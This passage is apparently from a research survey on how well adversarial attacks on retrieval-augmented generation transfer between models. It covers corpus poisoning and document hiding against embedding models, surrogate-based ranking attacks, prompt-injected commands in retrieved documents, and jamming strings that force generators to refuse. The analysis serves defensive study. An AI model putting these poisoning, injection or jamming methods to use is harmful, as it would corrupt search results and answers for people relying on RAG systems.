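The passages optimised against DIVER mixed English with fragments of Chinese, German and Turkish. A model with a different vocabulary or less training in those languages would probably encode such text quite differently, so the passages may not work on it.

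Li and colleagues point out that direct transfer is a weak form of black-box attack. In stronger attacks, the attacker first trains a surrogate to imitate the target, which requires access to the target's results, and then optimises against the surrogate. The researchers didn't attempt this because training a faithful imitation of each large model would have been expensive, and a poor imitation would have made the targets look safer than they are.

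A better optimiser than HotFlip might also produce passages that transfer better. In one test, GASLITE's passages were still retrieved after the collection and the questions changed, but the embedding model stayed the same. Ben-Tov and Sharif built ten passages about Harry Potter for MiniLM, using search queries from MS MARCO. They then added the passages to the text of the seven novels in an open-source chat application that also used MiniLM. The application split the books into chunks and often merged the passages with ordinary text, but it still retrieved at least one of them among its top three results for 65% of 20 new questions. The malicious message alone was retrieved for 5%.

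Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked three models with newer designs, including one from the Qwen3 family, and their passages reached the top ten for every known query. GASLITE therefore works on many kinds of embedding model, but these results don't show whether one passage works on several, because they built new passages for each model.

### Copying the vector of a genuine document

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) reports better transfer with a different kind of attack, which needs no queries. The attacker picks a document that already ranks well and creates a nonsensical text with nearly the same vector, so that users find useless text at the top of their results.

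HotFlip changes one token at a time, while this attack changes the whole document at once. The embedding model gives each token in the document a vector that depends on its context. A small neural network alters these vectors, and a second network, trained beforehand, turns the altered vectors back into text. When the vectors are unaltered, the second network recovers about 98% to 99% of the original tokens. The attacker trains the first network afresh for each document to minimise

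$$L = L_{\text{distance}} - \min(L_{\text{words}},\, 5)$$

The first term measures how far the vectors have moved. The second measures how badly the altered vectors predict the original words, so it grows as the wording changes. Here is how three possible alterations might score:

| Alteration | Distance | Change in wording | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.4 | 3 | −2.6 |
| Moderate | 0.9 | 5 | −4.1 |
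| Drastic | 2.5 | 9 | −2.5 |

Training favours the moderate alteration because it has the lowest value. Without the cap of 5, the drastic alteration would score −6.5 and training would favour it instead, although its vectors have moved much further from the original.

On SimLM, the model they were optimised against, these documents reached the top ten for 32% to 50% of queries, depending on the dataset. HotFlip did better on all six datasets, with 45% to 77%. But the new method was about four times as fast, at around two minutes per document, and it produced text to which a language model assigned a much higher probability.

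Li, Lupart and colleagues then tested the same documents on four other ranking models. Their method transferred better than HotFlip on most datasets. They suggest this is because its text is closer to ordinary language.

This is limited evidence about embedding models, because only one of the four targets, DPR, ranks documents by comparing a single vector for the query with one for the document. The others compare the two texts token by token or process them together. DPR was also harder to attack than two of the other three in almost every case.

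The measure of success is also lenient. An attack succeeds if the adversarial document ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant document. In TREC DL 19, one of the collections, each query has 95 relevant documents on average, and the lowest-ranked one may be hundreds of places down. On SimLM itself, documents made by adding random noise to the vectors succeeded for 74% of that collection's queries, but reached the top 50 for only 5% and the top ten for 2%. A document can therefore transfer well by this measure and still have almost no chance of entering a RAG system's prompt.

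The simplest method in the comparison, which replaces 30% of a document's tokens with random ones, transferred best. Li, Lupart and colleagues discount it because the result is too similar to the original document to count as useless. That objection doesn't apply to an attacker who imitates a genuine page and changes one fact, because the attacker wants the copy to resemble the original, and such a page needs no optimisation against any model.

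### Prefixes built for one known query

Chang and colleagues tested an easier case, in which the attacker knows the exact query. They built ten-token prefixes for the command to reply "Yes" on each of eight embedding models and tested the resulting documents on all eight. The table shows success at 5 on FiQA. Each row is a target, and each column is the model that the attacker used to build the prefix:

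| Target | GTE | Contriever | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Voyage | OpenAI | Qwen v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Contriever | 40 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
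| Voyage | 60 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| Qwen v4 | 70 | 60 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

All values are percentages. "GTE" here is GTE-ModernBERT, a much smaller model than the GTE model on which HotFlip failed completely. "Contriever" is the version trained on MS MARCO, and "Qwen v4" is Alibaba Cloud's commercial text-embedding-v4.

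The average over the 56 pairs of different source and target models is 61%. GTE-ModernBERT never retrieved the command without a prefix, so prefixes built on other models help.

According to the paper's text, prefixes built on Qwen3 0.6B achieve only 10% on OpenAI's model, but the figure shows 30% for that pair and 10% for prefixes built on Qwen3 8B. The text probably has the wrong Qwen model. The 74% average in the text for prefixes built on OpenAI's model includes their 90% on that model itself. On the other seven models, they average 71%, still the highest of any source model.

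All 64 values are multiples of ten, so each is probably based on about ten queries, although Chang and colleagues describe using 100 per dataset. The difference between 10% and 30% may therefore be only two queries. With ten queries, a result of 30% is compatible with a true rate between 7% and 65%, and a result of 90% with a true rate above about 55%. Single cells are therefore weak evidence. Averages over many cells are more reliable, but a few easy or difficult queries could still skew them if each cell used the same ones.

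Chang and colleagues emphasise that prefixes built on one Qwen model work well on the others. They suspect that an attacker needs to know, or guess well, what kind of embedding model the target uses. But almost any prefix works on the Qwen models, as the averages show:

| Prefix built on | Tested on another Qwen model | Tested on another non-Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| A Qwen model | 91% | 36% |
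| A non-Qwen model | 81% | 39% |

Using a Qwen surrogate raises the success rate by about ten points when the target is also a Qwen model, but the choice of target matters far more. Success averaged over the other seven sources ranges from 20% when the target is OpenAI's model to 91% when it is Qwen3 0.6B. Success averaged over the other seven targets ranges only from 56% for prefixes built on Contriever to 71% for those built on OpenAI's model. Much of the apparent transfer within the Qwen family occurs because Qwen models are easy targets.

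Transfer between two models can also work much better in one direction than the other. Prefixes built on OpenAI's model succeeded for 80% to 100% of queries on the Qwen models, but those built on the Qwen models succeeded for only 10% to 30% on OpenAI's. An attacker therefore can't infer that a model is vulnerable to prefixes built on other models just because prefixes built on it work on them.

### Why do the studies disagree?

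| | HotFlip reproduction | Eight-model study | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Unseen | Unseen | Known |
| Optimised text | 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens | 50 passages of 50 tokens | One prefix of 10 tokens |
| Other text in the document | None | None | Unrelated command |
| Success counted in | Top 20 | Top 20 | Top 5 |
| Documents in the collection | 2.7 or 8.8 million | 2.7 to 8.8 million | 58,000 |
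| Success on other models | Mostly 0.0% | Always below 1% | 0–100%, average 61% |

Several of these differences make the disagreement more surprising, because they should have made success easier in the two negative studies. Those studies inserted up to 50 passages, counted any appearance in the top 20 and allowed the whole passage to be optimised. Chang and colleagues inserted one document, required a place in the top five and attached a command unrelated to the query.

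The choice of embedding models doesn't explain the gap either. Chang and colleagues' test and the eight-model study both included Qwen3 8B and a version of Contriever. Documents optimised for Contriever succeeded on Qwen3 8B for 70% of queries in Chang and colleagues' test, but for less than 1% in the eight-model study.

Collection size is a more plausible cause, since FiQA has about a fiftieth as many documents as Natural Questions. But size was a poor predictor of success when Chang and colleagues built and tested prefixes on the same model. Their ten-token prefixes always succeeded on HotpotQA, one of the collections where transfer failed in the eight-model study. MS MARCO may be different, since it was difficult for their prefixes even without transfer.

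The most important difference is probably whether the attacker knows the query. A prefix for a known query has to resemble one text, and words on the query's subject are likely to help on any embedding model. The most common token in the FiQA prefixes was "business", so the search finds such words at least sometimes. A passage for unseen queries has to be close to the average of a large and varied group of queries. No ordinary phrase is about all of them, so the search may have to rely more on odd combinations of tokens that only the source model places near the average.

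A document optimised for a known query can also lose more similarity and still be retrieved. For example, if retrieval requires a similarity of 0.70 and moving to another model lowers similarity by 0.15, a document that scored 0.90 on the original model falls to 0.75 and is still retrieved, but one that scored 0.78 falls to 0.63 and isn't. Passages optimised for unseen queries usually have a smaller margin, since most of them already fail for most queries on the original model.

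This can't be the full explanation. Passages optimised for BGE-M3 reached the top 20 for more than half of the HotpotQA queries on BGE-M3 itself, presumably by a comfortable margin in some cases, but for almost none on any other model.

Other differences between the studies are confounded with this one. Fifty freely chosen tokens give a search more opportunity to exploit one model's peculiarities than ten tokens attached to a fixed command. HotFlip follows the source model's gradients, which Li and colleagues suspect makes its passages too dependent on that model, while the cross-entropy search uses only the model's output vectors. To separate these causes, a study would have to use HotFlip for single known queries, or the cross-entropy search for unseen ones, and test the resulting documents on other models. None of the three studies did this.

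The three studies aren't independent, because the two negative ones come from the same group at the University of Amsterdam and use the same attack. Their results agree across different models, but they don't show how well other attacks would transfer.

### Does a transferred prefix beat copying the query?

Query repetition needs no surrogate, so a transferred prefix is only worth building if it does better than a copied query on the same target. Chang and colleagues' prefixes did better than query repetition at every length on GTE-ModernBERT, but they had built the prefixes on that model. Their test of transfer has no figures for query repetition.

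The closest comparison uses the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO. Prefixes built on the other seven models put the command in that model's top five results for 34% of queries on average. When Ben-Tov and Sharif attached a copy of the query to an unrelated statement, the same model ranked the document first for 14% of queries and in the top ten for 59%. Their top-five rate must lie between 14% and 59%, as 34% does, so either method could be better. The collections and attached texts also differed.

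Transferred prefixes average an 85% success rate on the Qwen models, which leaves less room for improvement than on OpenAI's model, where they average only 20%. Copying the query into the document might work just as often on the Qwen models. If it did much better than transferred prefixes on OpenAI's model, an attacker who suspected that the target used that model would have no reason to use a surrogate.

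An attacker could also combine an optimised prefix with a copied question. In the Enron email test, the combination gave a higher similarity than either alone, but the attacker had built the prefix on the system's own embedding model. On a different model, the prefix might add to the effect of the copied question or dilute it, as any unrelated text would.

A transferable passage would be much more useful against unseen queries, because the attacker has no query to copy. The two Amsterdam studies found almost no transfer in this setting.

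## Why does transfer between embedding models succeed or fail?

All good embedding models have to place texts with similar meanings close together, but they can differ in how they treat everything else. An optimised document can therefore gain similarity to a query either from words about the query's subject, which should raise its score on any good model, or from tokens that one particular model happens to place near the query. The search uses only the total score, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of gain.

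### Shared meaning and the quirks of one model

As a simplification, suppose that the similarity of document x to the query on model M is a sum of two parts:

$$s_M(x) = m(x) + u_M(x)$$

Here m is the part that all good models share, and u_M is peculiar to model M. Suppose an attacker compares two prefixes on a surrogate:

| Prefix | Shared part | Surrogate's quirk | Target's quirk | Score on surrogate | Score on target |
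|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about opening times | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Odd tokens | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The search chooses the odd tokens, which do much worse on the target. How much of a prefix's gain transfers depends on how much each part varies between candidates. If the parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_m² and σ_u², the expected share that transfers is

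$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

If the quirks have three times the variance of the shared part, only a quarter of the gain transfers. Searching over arbitrary tokens increases the variance of the quirks, σ_u². Restricting the search to readable sentences about the subject probably reduces it, which supports the argument in *MIRAGE* that readable text should work on many models.

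*Illusions of Relevance* provides some evidence for this explanation. Tamber and Lin inserted query terms into arbitrary passages and arbitrary sentences into relevant passages. Both edits rely on ordinary meaning, and they fooled embedding models, rerankers and language models used to judge relevance.

Li and colleagues, who ran the eight-model study, also tested how the models reacted to altered queries. On MS MARCO, replacing words with synonyms lowered every model's ranking quality by 22% to 27%. Misspellings lowered it by about 42% for Contriever but only 6% to 12% for the three general-purpose models adapted from language models. The models thus reacted similarly to real words but very differently to unfamiliar strings. This is indirect evidence about adversarial documents, since the researchers altered only the queries.

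### Vector length

Passages optimised against Contriever succeed partly because their vectors are long, which doesn't help on a model that ranks by cosine similarity. This may also explain why Contriever was the easiest model to attack directly but resisted passages optimised against the other models. A search on a model that ignores vector length wouldn't select for passages with long vectors on Contriever. Li and colleagues don't report the vector lengths of the transferred passages, so this explanation is a guess.

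Chang and colleagues used cosine similarity for all eight of their models, including a version of Contriever, so their prefixes couldn't score higher by producing longer embedding vectors. This removed one obstacle to transfer, but it can explain only a little of their better results, because in the eight-model study, passages built on models other than Contriever also failed to transfer among those models.

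### How evenly the vectors spread

Some embedding models spread texts in all directions, while others put them in a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts have high similarity. Li and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of documents. On MS MARCO, models with a higher average were easier to attack with poisoned passages (correlation 0.91).

This correlation comes from only seven models, because the researchers left out Contriever, whose results depend on vector length. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.99. With 50 passages, the attack succeeded for 6% to 10% of queries on three of the models and for less than 1% on the other four, so the result is close to a comparison of two small groups. The researchers also calculated 36 correlations between measures of spread and measures of robustness, and report no significant correlation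 with poisoning on the other two datasets. Most importantly, the correlation is for attacks on a model whose weights the attacker has, not for transfer.

Narrow spread may also be a symptom rather than a cause. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with a penalty for high similarity between documents. On FiQA, this lowered average similarity from 0.80 to 0.14 without changing search quality, but the model didn't become consistently more robust to reworded queries. They don't report repeating the poisoning attack on the fine-tuned model.

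Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B was also the easiest target for prefixes built on other models, and Chang and colleagues' transfer test used FiQA too. This fits the idea that documents built on other models transfer more readily to a model with a narrow spread, but neither study measured both spread and transfer across several models.

### Model size

Larger Qwen3 models were usually harder to poison directly, although on Natural Questions the 4-billion-parameter model was slightly more resistant than the 8-billion one. Prefixes transferred from other models showed a similar but weak trend. In Chang and colleagues' test, they succeeded for an average of 91% of queries on the smallest Qwen3 model, 87% on the middle one and 81% on the largest.

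Model size is a poor predictor of how hard a target is when comparing different model families. Contriever and GTE-ModernBERT, the smallest models in that test with a published size, each have fewer than 140 million parameters, but they were much harder targets than any of the Qwen3 models.

### Moving and scattering the tokens

Chang and colleagues tested whether a prefix's position matters, which it wouldn't if tokens worked only through their individual meanings. They took prefixes optimised for the start of a document and inserted them further in. On most models, the document still reached the top five for more than half of the queries wherever the prefix was. But on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, success fell from 80% to almost zero when the prefix came after the first 20 tokens.

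Scattering the tokens removed most of their effect on both OpenAI's model and Contriever. In the test that kept the tokens together, Chang and colleagues name only OpenAI's model as an exception. Contriever therefore seems to need the tokens to be next to each other, while OpenAI's model seems to need them both next to each other and near the position for which the search chose them. They suggest that OpenAI's model encodes position more strongly than the others, but they can't check this without its weights.

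OpenAI's model and Contriever were also the two hardest targets for prefixes built on other models. This may be because a prefix arranged to suit one model loses much of its effect on another that is sensitive to arrangement. But GTE-ModernBERT and Voyage tolerated scattering about as well as the Qwen models and were still much harder targets, so sensitivity to arrangement is at most part of the explanation.

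### Training a surrogate to imitate the target

An attacker who can query the target can try to reduce the mismatch by sending it many queries, recording the order of the results and training a surrogate model to reproduce that order. If the target usually ranks practical information above history for questions about visiting museums, the surrogate should learn to do the same. The attacker then uses the surrogate's weights to optimise the document.

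Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, compared several attacks that use surrogates in this way. The attacks targeted rerankers, which process the query and document together. The success rates therefore don't apply directly to embedding models, but they do show how much the surrogate matters.

PRADA, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, uses the surrogate's gradients to find the most important words in a document and replaces up to 20 of them with near-synonyms. PAT and Brittle-BERT each add up to 12 tokens at the start of the document, and PAT is also designed to keep them fluent. IDEM uses a language model to write 500 sentences connecting the document to the query, then uses the surrogate to help choose one.

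Bigdeli and colleagues trained one surrogate on the target's rankings for 6,837 queries. On a scale from 0 to 100, its mean reciprocal rank on ordinary searches was 37.0, close to the target's 39.5. They compared it with a generic model that had learned from Natural Questions and never from the target, which scored 21.0. The table shows how often each attack moved a document from a rank between 51 and 100 into the top ten:

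| Attack | With the imitation | With the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 2.7% |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3% | 43.4% |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 65.3% |
| EMPRA | 95.6% | 74.3% |

A poor surrogate makes a target look safer than it is because the search optimises the document for the wrong scores. When PAT used the generic model as its surrogate, 97% of its attacks on the target failed. With a better surrogate, the same attack on the same target worked more than ten times as often. Someone who saw only the first result could mistake it for real resistance. Similarly, the near-zero rates of direct transfer between embedding models show only that a particular combination of surrogate and optimiser failed, and another combination might work.

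A good surrogate doesn't seem to work mainly by learning features unique to its target. When Bigdeli and colleagues tested the same documents on two rerankers that the surrogate had not imitated, EMPRA still moved 92% and 90% of them into the top ten, and Brittle-BERT moved 84% and 72%. All three rerankers were trained on MS MARCO, so the surrogate may have learned what models trained on that dataset have in common, which can include biases as well as meaning.

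### Can an attack depend less on its surrogate?

Bigdeli and colleagues designed EMPRA to avoid training an imitation model. It moves the vector of a sentence in the document in 25 small steps towards the vector of an anchor text, which can be the query, the top-ranked document or the most similar sentence in that document. A second program turns the moved vector back into text. EMPRA then inserts each new sentence at every position in the document and keeps the version with the best combined score for coherence and relevance.

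EMPRA still depends on a surrogate, because it chooses between candidates using relevance scores from a ranking model that the attacker picks. Bigdeli and colleagues tried six surrogates. The best result, 95.6%, came from a model trained to imitate the target on 6,837 queries. An imitation trained on only 200 queries gave 83.1%, while four generic models gave 85.2%, 84.4%, 82.5% and 74.3%, so a small amount of access to the target brought little benefit. The generic model that ranked ordinary search results best gave the weakest attack, so an attacker can't choose a surrogate by its search quality alone.

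Copying the query into the document, without using a surrogate, succeeded for 86.9% of the documents, a higher rate than EMPRA achieved with any model except the best imitation. For documents that started near rank 1,000, copying the query again beat EMPRA with every model except the best imitation. It succeeded for 47.8% of them, compared with 35.1% to 47.6% for EMPRA with the other five models. Bigdeli and colleagues argue that EMPRA's text is more fluent and that a copied query is easier to detect.

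### Hiding a document without knowing the query

The document-hiding attack in *Someone Hid It!* can't use a model that imitates the target, because the attacker can't query the target. The attacker also doesn't know the users' queries or the rest of the collection, and appends only ten tokens to the document.

The attack relies on the idea that embedding models group texts by topic. Li, Cao and colleagues define this precisely. Let 𝒳 be a set of texts on one topic and X′ a text outside it. Model f separates X′ from the topic by a gap ε if, for all texts X_i, X_j and X_k in 𝒳,

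$$\text{sim}(f(X_i), f(X_j)) \ge \text{sim}(f(X_k), f(X')) + \varepsilon$$

The value p_ε is the share of outside texts that meet this condition. Suppose the two least similar texts about a museum have a similarity of 0.60. A bus timetable with a similarity of at most 0.35 to any of the museum texts is separated from them by at least 0.2, but a guide to another museum with a similarity of 0.50 to one of them isn't. If 90 of 100 outside texts are separated by at least 0.2, p_0.2 is 90%.

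The researchers tested this on three embedding models with 240 documents that a language model had written about 24 topics. Qwen1.5-7B separated chemical engineering from all other texts when no gap was required, and from 88% of them when the required gap was 0.3. For comedy films, the shares were 87% and 0%. Most topics did well when no gap was required, but each model had at least one political topic with a share below 2%. The definition is fragile because it depends on the least similar pair of documents in a topic. In Qwen1.5-7B, two documents about Chinese politics had a similarity of 0.05, so almost no outside text could meet the condition.

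Since the attacker doesn't know the query, the attack tries to lower the document's similarity to the worst case, which is whichever text on the topic is closest to it. If g is the surrogate and d′ the altered document, the aim is to find

$$\arg\min_{d'}\ \max_{X \in \mathcal{X}}\ \text{sim}(g(d'), g(X))$$

Suppose two versions of a document have these similarities to three likely queries:

| Version | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Average | Highest |
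|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Version A has the lower average, but a user who asks the first query may still find it. The min-max objective prefers version B.

The program can't check every text on the topic, so a language model first writes a sample of queries that the document might answer. The program then changes the ten appended tokens to lower the document's highest similarity to any query, changes the queries to bring them closer to the document again, and repeats both steps. The altered queries represent the user queries closest to the document. The program uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a gradient-guided token search similar to HotFlip, with Qwen1.5-4B as the surrogate. Li, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that alternating between the two steps may not find the tokens that work best against the closest possible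 queries.

By default, the attack doesn't use the surrogate's finished vectors. It compares token embeddings, which don't depend on context, and averages the similarity over all pairs of document and query tokens. The researchers found that this worked better. The table shows the share of relevant documents that still appeared in the top 25 after different versions of the attack, averaged over four datasets:

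| Version of the attack | Qwen1.5-7B | EmbeddingGemma | Jina v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed queries, finished vectors | 34.1% | 31.6% | 33.9% |
| Changing queries, finished vectors | 34.2% | 30.2% | 33.1% |
| Changing queries, token embeddings | 28.5% | 29.8% | 32.9% |

Li, Cao and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the changing queries. But on Qwen1.5-7B, the changing queries made no difference on average, while token embeddings lowered the share by almost six points. On the other two models, the changing queries helped more than token embeddings did, though both effects were small. Qwen1.5-7B belongs to the same family as the surrogate and may have similar token embeddings. If so, the largest effect comes partly from a similarity that an attacker can't count on.

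### Does the theorem explain the transfer?

Li, Cao and colleagues also state a theorem about when the attack transfers. Suppose that, on the surrogate, the altered document's highest similarity to the topic is below the lowest similarity within the topic by a gap ε_g. Then, with probability p_ε, the document's similarity to the user's query on the target f should satisfy

$$\text{sim}(f(d'), f(q)) \le \min_{X_i, X_j \in \mathcal{X}} \text{sim}(f(X_i), f(X_j)) - \varepsilon_f$$

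The right-hand side in the paper has the surrogate g instead of f, presumably by mistake. The first step of the proof is to conclude from the surrogate's similarities that the altered document is outside the topic. The second is to argue that, because the target separates most outside texts from the topic, it will probably separate this one.

A biology article with ten odd tokens at the end is still about biology, even if the surrogate places it elsewhere, so it doesn't follow that the document has left the topic. If the article still belongs to the topic, a target that groups topics well should keep it close to the query, which is the opposite of what the theorem predicts. The theorem also assumes that the surrogate and the target are independent, in which case a mistake by the surrogate is no reason to expect the same mistake from the target. Finally, p_ε describes outside texts in general,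 but the attacker has deliberately chosen an unusual one.

The researchers checked a simplified version in which the topic contained only the query and the original document. When the surrogate met the theorem's condition, the document's similarity to the query on the target model fell in 59% to 80% of cases, depending on the dataset, but it fell by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 8%. The attack thus usually lowers similarity, as intended, but only slightly. The paper doesn't compare the attack with appending ten random tokens, which might also lower similarity in many cases.

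### How well did the documents stay hidden?

Li, Cao and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets from BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult searches, covering economics, psychology, biology and robotics. Each has about 100 queries and 50,000 to 62,000 documents. The researchers appended ten tokens to every relevant document and measured recall, the share of relevant documents among the top results. Recall at 25 fell by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points on six of the seven embedding models and hardly changed on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Recall at 50, averaged over the four datasets, shows the same pattern:

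| Embedding model | Before | After | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | 6.7 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | 4.2 |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 2.6 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 2.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | 2.0 |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 0.4 |

Even on Qwen1.5-7B, recall fell by only about 15% of its original value, so the attack is unreliable for hiding one particular document. The result is still better evidence of transfer to unknown queries than the poisoning studies, because the same ten tokens had some effect on several unrelated models.

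On EmbeddingGemma, the tokens also worked better at the beginning or end of the document than in the middle. Changing the number of appended tokens made little difference, but increasing the number of sampled queries from five to ten helped on every model tested.

Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B resisted the attack because its developers may have trained it against injected text. This is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' results, in which the same model was the easiest target for prefixes built on other models. A narrow spread of vectors might explain both findings. If most texts are already close together, it may be easy to bring a document near a query with a few tokens but hard to move it away from one. This explanation is speculative because the tests used different datasets and kinds of document.

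The two models with the lowest recall before the attack also lost the least recall. This matches the theorem's prediction that better models are more vulnerable, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

### Is hiding easier than promoting?

Geometry suggests that hiding a document might be easier than promoting it. To promote a document, an attacker has to move its vector towards the query, but moving it in almost any other direction will hide it. In two dimensions, a quarter of all directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to a given query. In three dimensions, 15% do, and in the hundreds of dimensions that embedding models use, the share is close to zero. Hiding should also depend less on knowing the query. If all the queries about a topic are close together, a document that moves away from one moves away from the rest. This is an inference, and real texts don't fill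 the available directions evenly.

Li, Cao and colleagues ran one small test in which they reversed their attack to promote a document. They picked a random economics document and treated it as the correct result for every query. Recall at 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. A single success among the 103 queries would give about 1%, so these figures must be averages over several runs that the paper doesn't describe.

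The comparison favours hiding partly because of the documents' starting ranks. Many of the relevant documents were probably ranked close to the cut-off, so a small loss of similarity would be enough to remove them from the results. The random document probably started thousands of places down, too far for a small gain to bring it above the cut-off.

In a contrasting result from the same experiments, the researchers adapted PoisonedRAG by asking a language model to write tokens that would lower a document's rank for a known query. Recall at 50 instead rose by two to five points on all seven models, probably because the language model wrote words related to the query. On four of the models, this unintended promotion had a larger effect than the attempt to hide documents without knowing the query.

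An attacker who wants to hide a document also has to counteract its existing text. Suppose a model averages word vectors, and a document has 120 words with an average vector of (1, 0), the same as the query's. Adding ten words with an average vector of (0, 1) lowers its similarity to the query only from 1 to 0.997. Someone who writes a new document to promote has no existing text to counteract and can make the whole document about the right subject. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* presents an attack that generates such documents without knowing the query, and *MIRAGE* does the same with invented queries. Hiding a document may therefore be easier than promoting one when the attacker doesn't know the query and can only add a few tokens to an existing document, but not when the attacker can write the whole document.

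## Does a document that sways one language model sway another?

Even if a system retrieves an adversarial document, its generator may not respond to it as the attacker's surrogate did. This depends largely on what the answer part contains. It may be a string of tokens, meaningless to a reader, that was optimised by search against one generator. It may be a plain instruction, such as a command to ignore the other documents and reply "Yes". Or it may be fluent text that makes a false claim or makes the question look dangerous to answer.

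Token strings, instructions and fluent text are likely to transfer differently between generators. A token string exploits the way one generator happens to respond to odd text, and a generator with other weights may respond differently. Instructions exploit the fact that developers train nearly every chat model to follow them, but many developers also train their models to ignore instructions in retrieved documents, with varying success. Fluent text should transfer best because a generator in a RAG system must rely on the documents it receives to be useful, although it can still weigh one document against the others.

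### Optimised token strings

Interest in transferable strings grew in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues (not the Zou behind PoisonedRAG) argued in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a nonsensical suffix optimised on open models could also make proprietary chatbots comply with harmful requests. In later tests, such suffixes transferred much less consistently than the word "universal" suggests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* that these suffixes have become less effective as models have improved.

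Shafran and colleagues tested whether their jamming documents transfer. They took the documents that the hill climb had optimised against each of six small generators and tried them on the other five. The collection (Natural Questions), the embedding model (GTR-base) and the system prompt stayed the same. They counted only queries that both generators answered without the attack. The averages cover all three target refusals:

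| Generator | Released | Jammed by documents optimised on it | Jammed by documents optimised on the others | Range for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 2024 | 65% | 17% | 13–19% |
| Llama-2-7b | 2023 | 68% | 8% | 1–16% |
| Vicuna-13b | 2023 | 37% | 6% | 2–12% |
| Llama-2-13b | 2023 | 54% | 6% | 0–9% |
| Vicuna-7b | 2023 | 45% | 3% | 0–8% |
| Mistral-7b | 2023 | 36% | 3% | 0–8% |

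The average falls from 51% to 7%. Even between the two sizes of Llama-2, transferred documents jammed only 7% to 12% of queries. Llama-3.1 was the easiest target, perhaps because it left many queries unanswered even without an attack and was already close to refusing others.

The optimised tokens may contribute little even to these low rates. In Shafran and colleagues' earlier test on Llama-2-7b and Mistral, a document containing only the query and exclamation marks jammed more queries than the transferred documents did on average. The two tests used different samples of queries, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that optimising a string on another generator helps to jam either model.

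Shafran and colleagues also tried the documents on eight larger or proprietary models, all released in 2024:

| Target | Average jamming rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.5% | 5–13% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 1–8% |
| Gemini-1.5 Pro | 5.0% | 1–9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4.5% | 2–7% |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 0–8% |
| Gemini-1.5 Flash | 3.9% | 1–9% |
| Claude-3.5 Haiku | 3.6% | 1–6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.8% | 0–5% |

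They call this transfer limited but not negligible. We can't attribute even the 9.5% to the optimised tokens without knowing how often an unoptimised document would jam the same models.

All 14 models date from 2023 or 2024, so these results do not describe current ones. For newer generators, there is evidence on the direct attack but not on transfer. Li, Wang and colleagues ran the hill climb separately against nine generators released between 2024 and 2026, and it jammed 15% to 64% of queries, depending on the generator and dataset. On GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, the rate was 20% to 25%. A transferred string would probably jam fewer queries.

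### Why do the strings fail to carry over?

Shafran and colleagues point out that someone attacking a chatbot directly usually writes most of what the model reads. A jamming document is only one of five documents in the prompt, alongside a system prompt and a question the attacker didn't write. This explains why the adversarial string has little more influence than it needs. It doesn't fully explain the failure to transfer, because their test changed only the generator and kept the prompt the same.

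An experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues suggests that the strings are tuned to the prompt template as well as the generator. They kept each generator and its jamming documents but replaced the system's prompt template with another general-purpose one. On Natural Questions, the average success rate over nine generators fell from 33% to 8%. Changing the prompt weakened the attack nearly as much as changing the generator had in Shafran and colleagues' test. An attacker who correctly guessed the generator could still fail because the operator had worded the prompt differently.

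A search could look for strings that depend less on one generator by testing every candidate on several. If A_b^(j) is generator j's answer to candidate b, the program would keep the candidate with the highest average similarity to the refusal R:

$$b^* = \arg\max_{b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(\hat{E}(A_b^{(j)}), \hat{E}(R)\big)$$

Shafran and colleagues suggest scoring each candidate document by its average similarity across several generators, but leave it to future work. Suppose one candidate raises the similarity by 0.4 on one of three generators and does nothing on the others, while a second raises it by 0.2 on all three. The average gains are 0.13 and 0.20, so the program would keep the second candidate, although a search on that one generator alone would have kept the first. With three generators, each round would take three times as many queries as with one.

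### Plain instructions

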